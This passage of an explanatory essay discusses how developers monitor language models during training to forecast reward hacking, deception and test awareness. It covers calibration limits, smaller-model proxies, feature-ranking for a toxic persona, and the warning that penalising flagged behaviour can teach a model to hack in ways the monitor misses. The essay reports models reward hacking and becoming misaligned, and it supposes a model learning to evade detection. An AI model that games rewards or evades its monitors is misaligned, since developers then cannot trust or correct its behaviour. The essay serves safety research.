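Some developers already monitor models while they train. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring behaviour during training, and its risk report on the model also covers training monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card, an automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and checked them for internal features linked to reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. As described, the pipeline detects what the model is doing at the time. To forecast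 a behaviour from these features, Anthropic would need to know how long before the behaviour appears they become more active, and how often they do so when it never appears.

### What changes in a full-scale run

A company that does only one full-scale training run has almost no data for calibrating an alarm. Howe's method uses earlier runs to turn an alarm into a predicted date, and the widest interval it can produce from n earlier runs covers a new run with probability n/(n + 1). One earlier run therefore gives at most 50% coverage, and 90% coverage requires nine. The earlier runs must be comparable to the new one, so a previous model trained with different data and settings may not count.

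Negative runs are even harder to get. Nobody can remove every loophole from thousands of realistic tasks the way Howe could remove every repeated passage from an artificial language. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that new hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. Small experiments don't necessarily provide negative runs either. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed.

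Smaller models are the obvious substitute, and SimHack shows that they can work when the task and the loophole stay the same. In other cases they would have been falsely reassuring. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so a trial run on an 8-billion-weight model would not have revealed it. The PRIME score of Beigi and colleagues' smallest model stayed low throughout. Smaller models could also give false alarms, since nearly identical early RankMe readings preceded different outcomes in two sizes of Pythia.

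Here too, the precursor has to be known beforehand. Beigi and colleagues asked about loopholes they had chosen, and Wang and colleagues identified the toxic persona by studying models that were already misaligned. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues also ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become, using only the fine-tuning data and no test for misalignment. The toxic persona was still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read through. But this followed a short fine-tuning run on uniformly bad data, where the harmful change was bound to stand out. In a long run that teaches a model thousands of useful things, the harmful feature could rank much lower.

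Using a monitor's alarms to guide training can also make the monitor less reliable. If developers penalise whatever the monitor flags, training may reward the model for hacking in ways that the monitor misses. Deng and colleagues give this danger as a reason to forecast hacking before the run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor to guide training, and hacking stayed near zero even when they trained for twice as long. They could confirm this because they had separate rules for recognising the known exploits. If an exploit were unknown, the absence of alarms could mean either that the model had stopped hacking or that it had learned to avoid detection.
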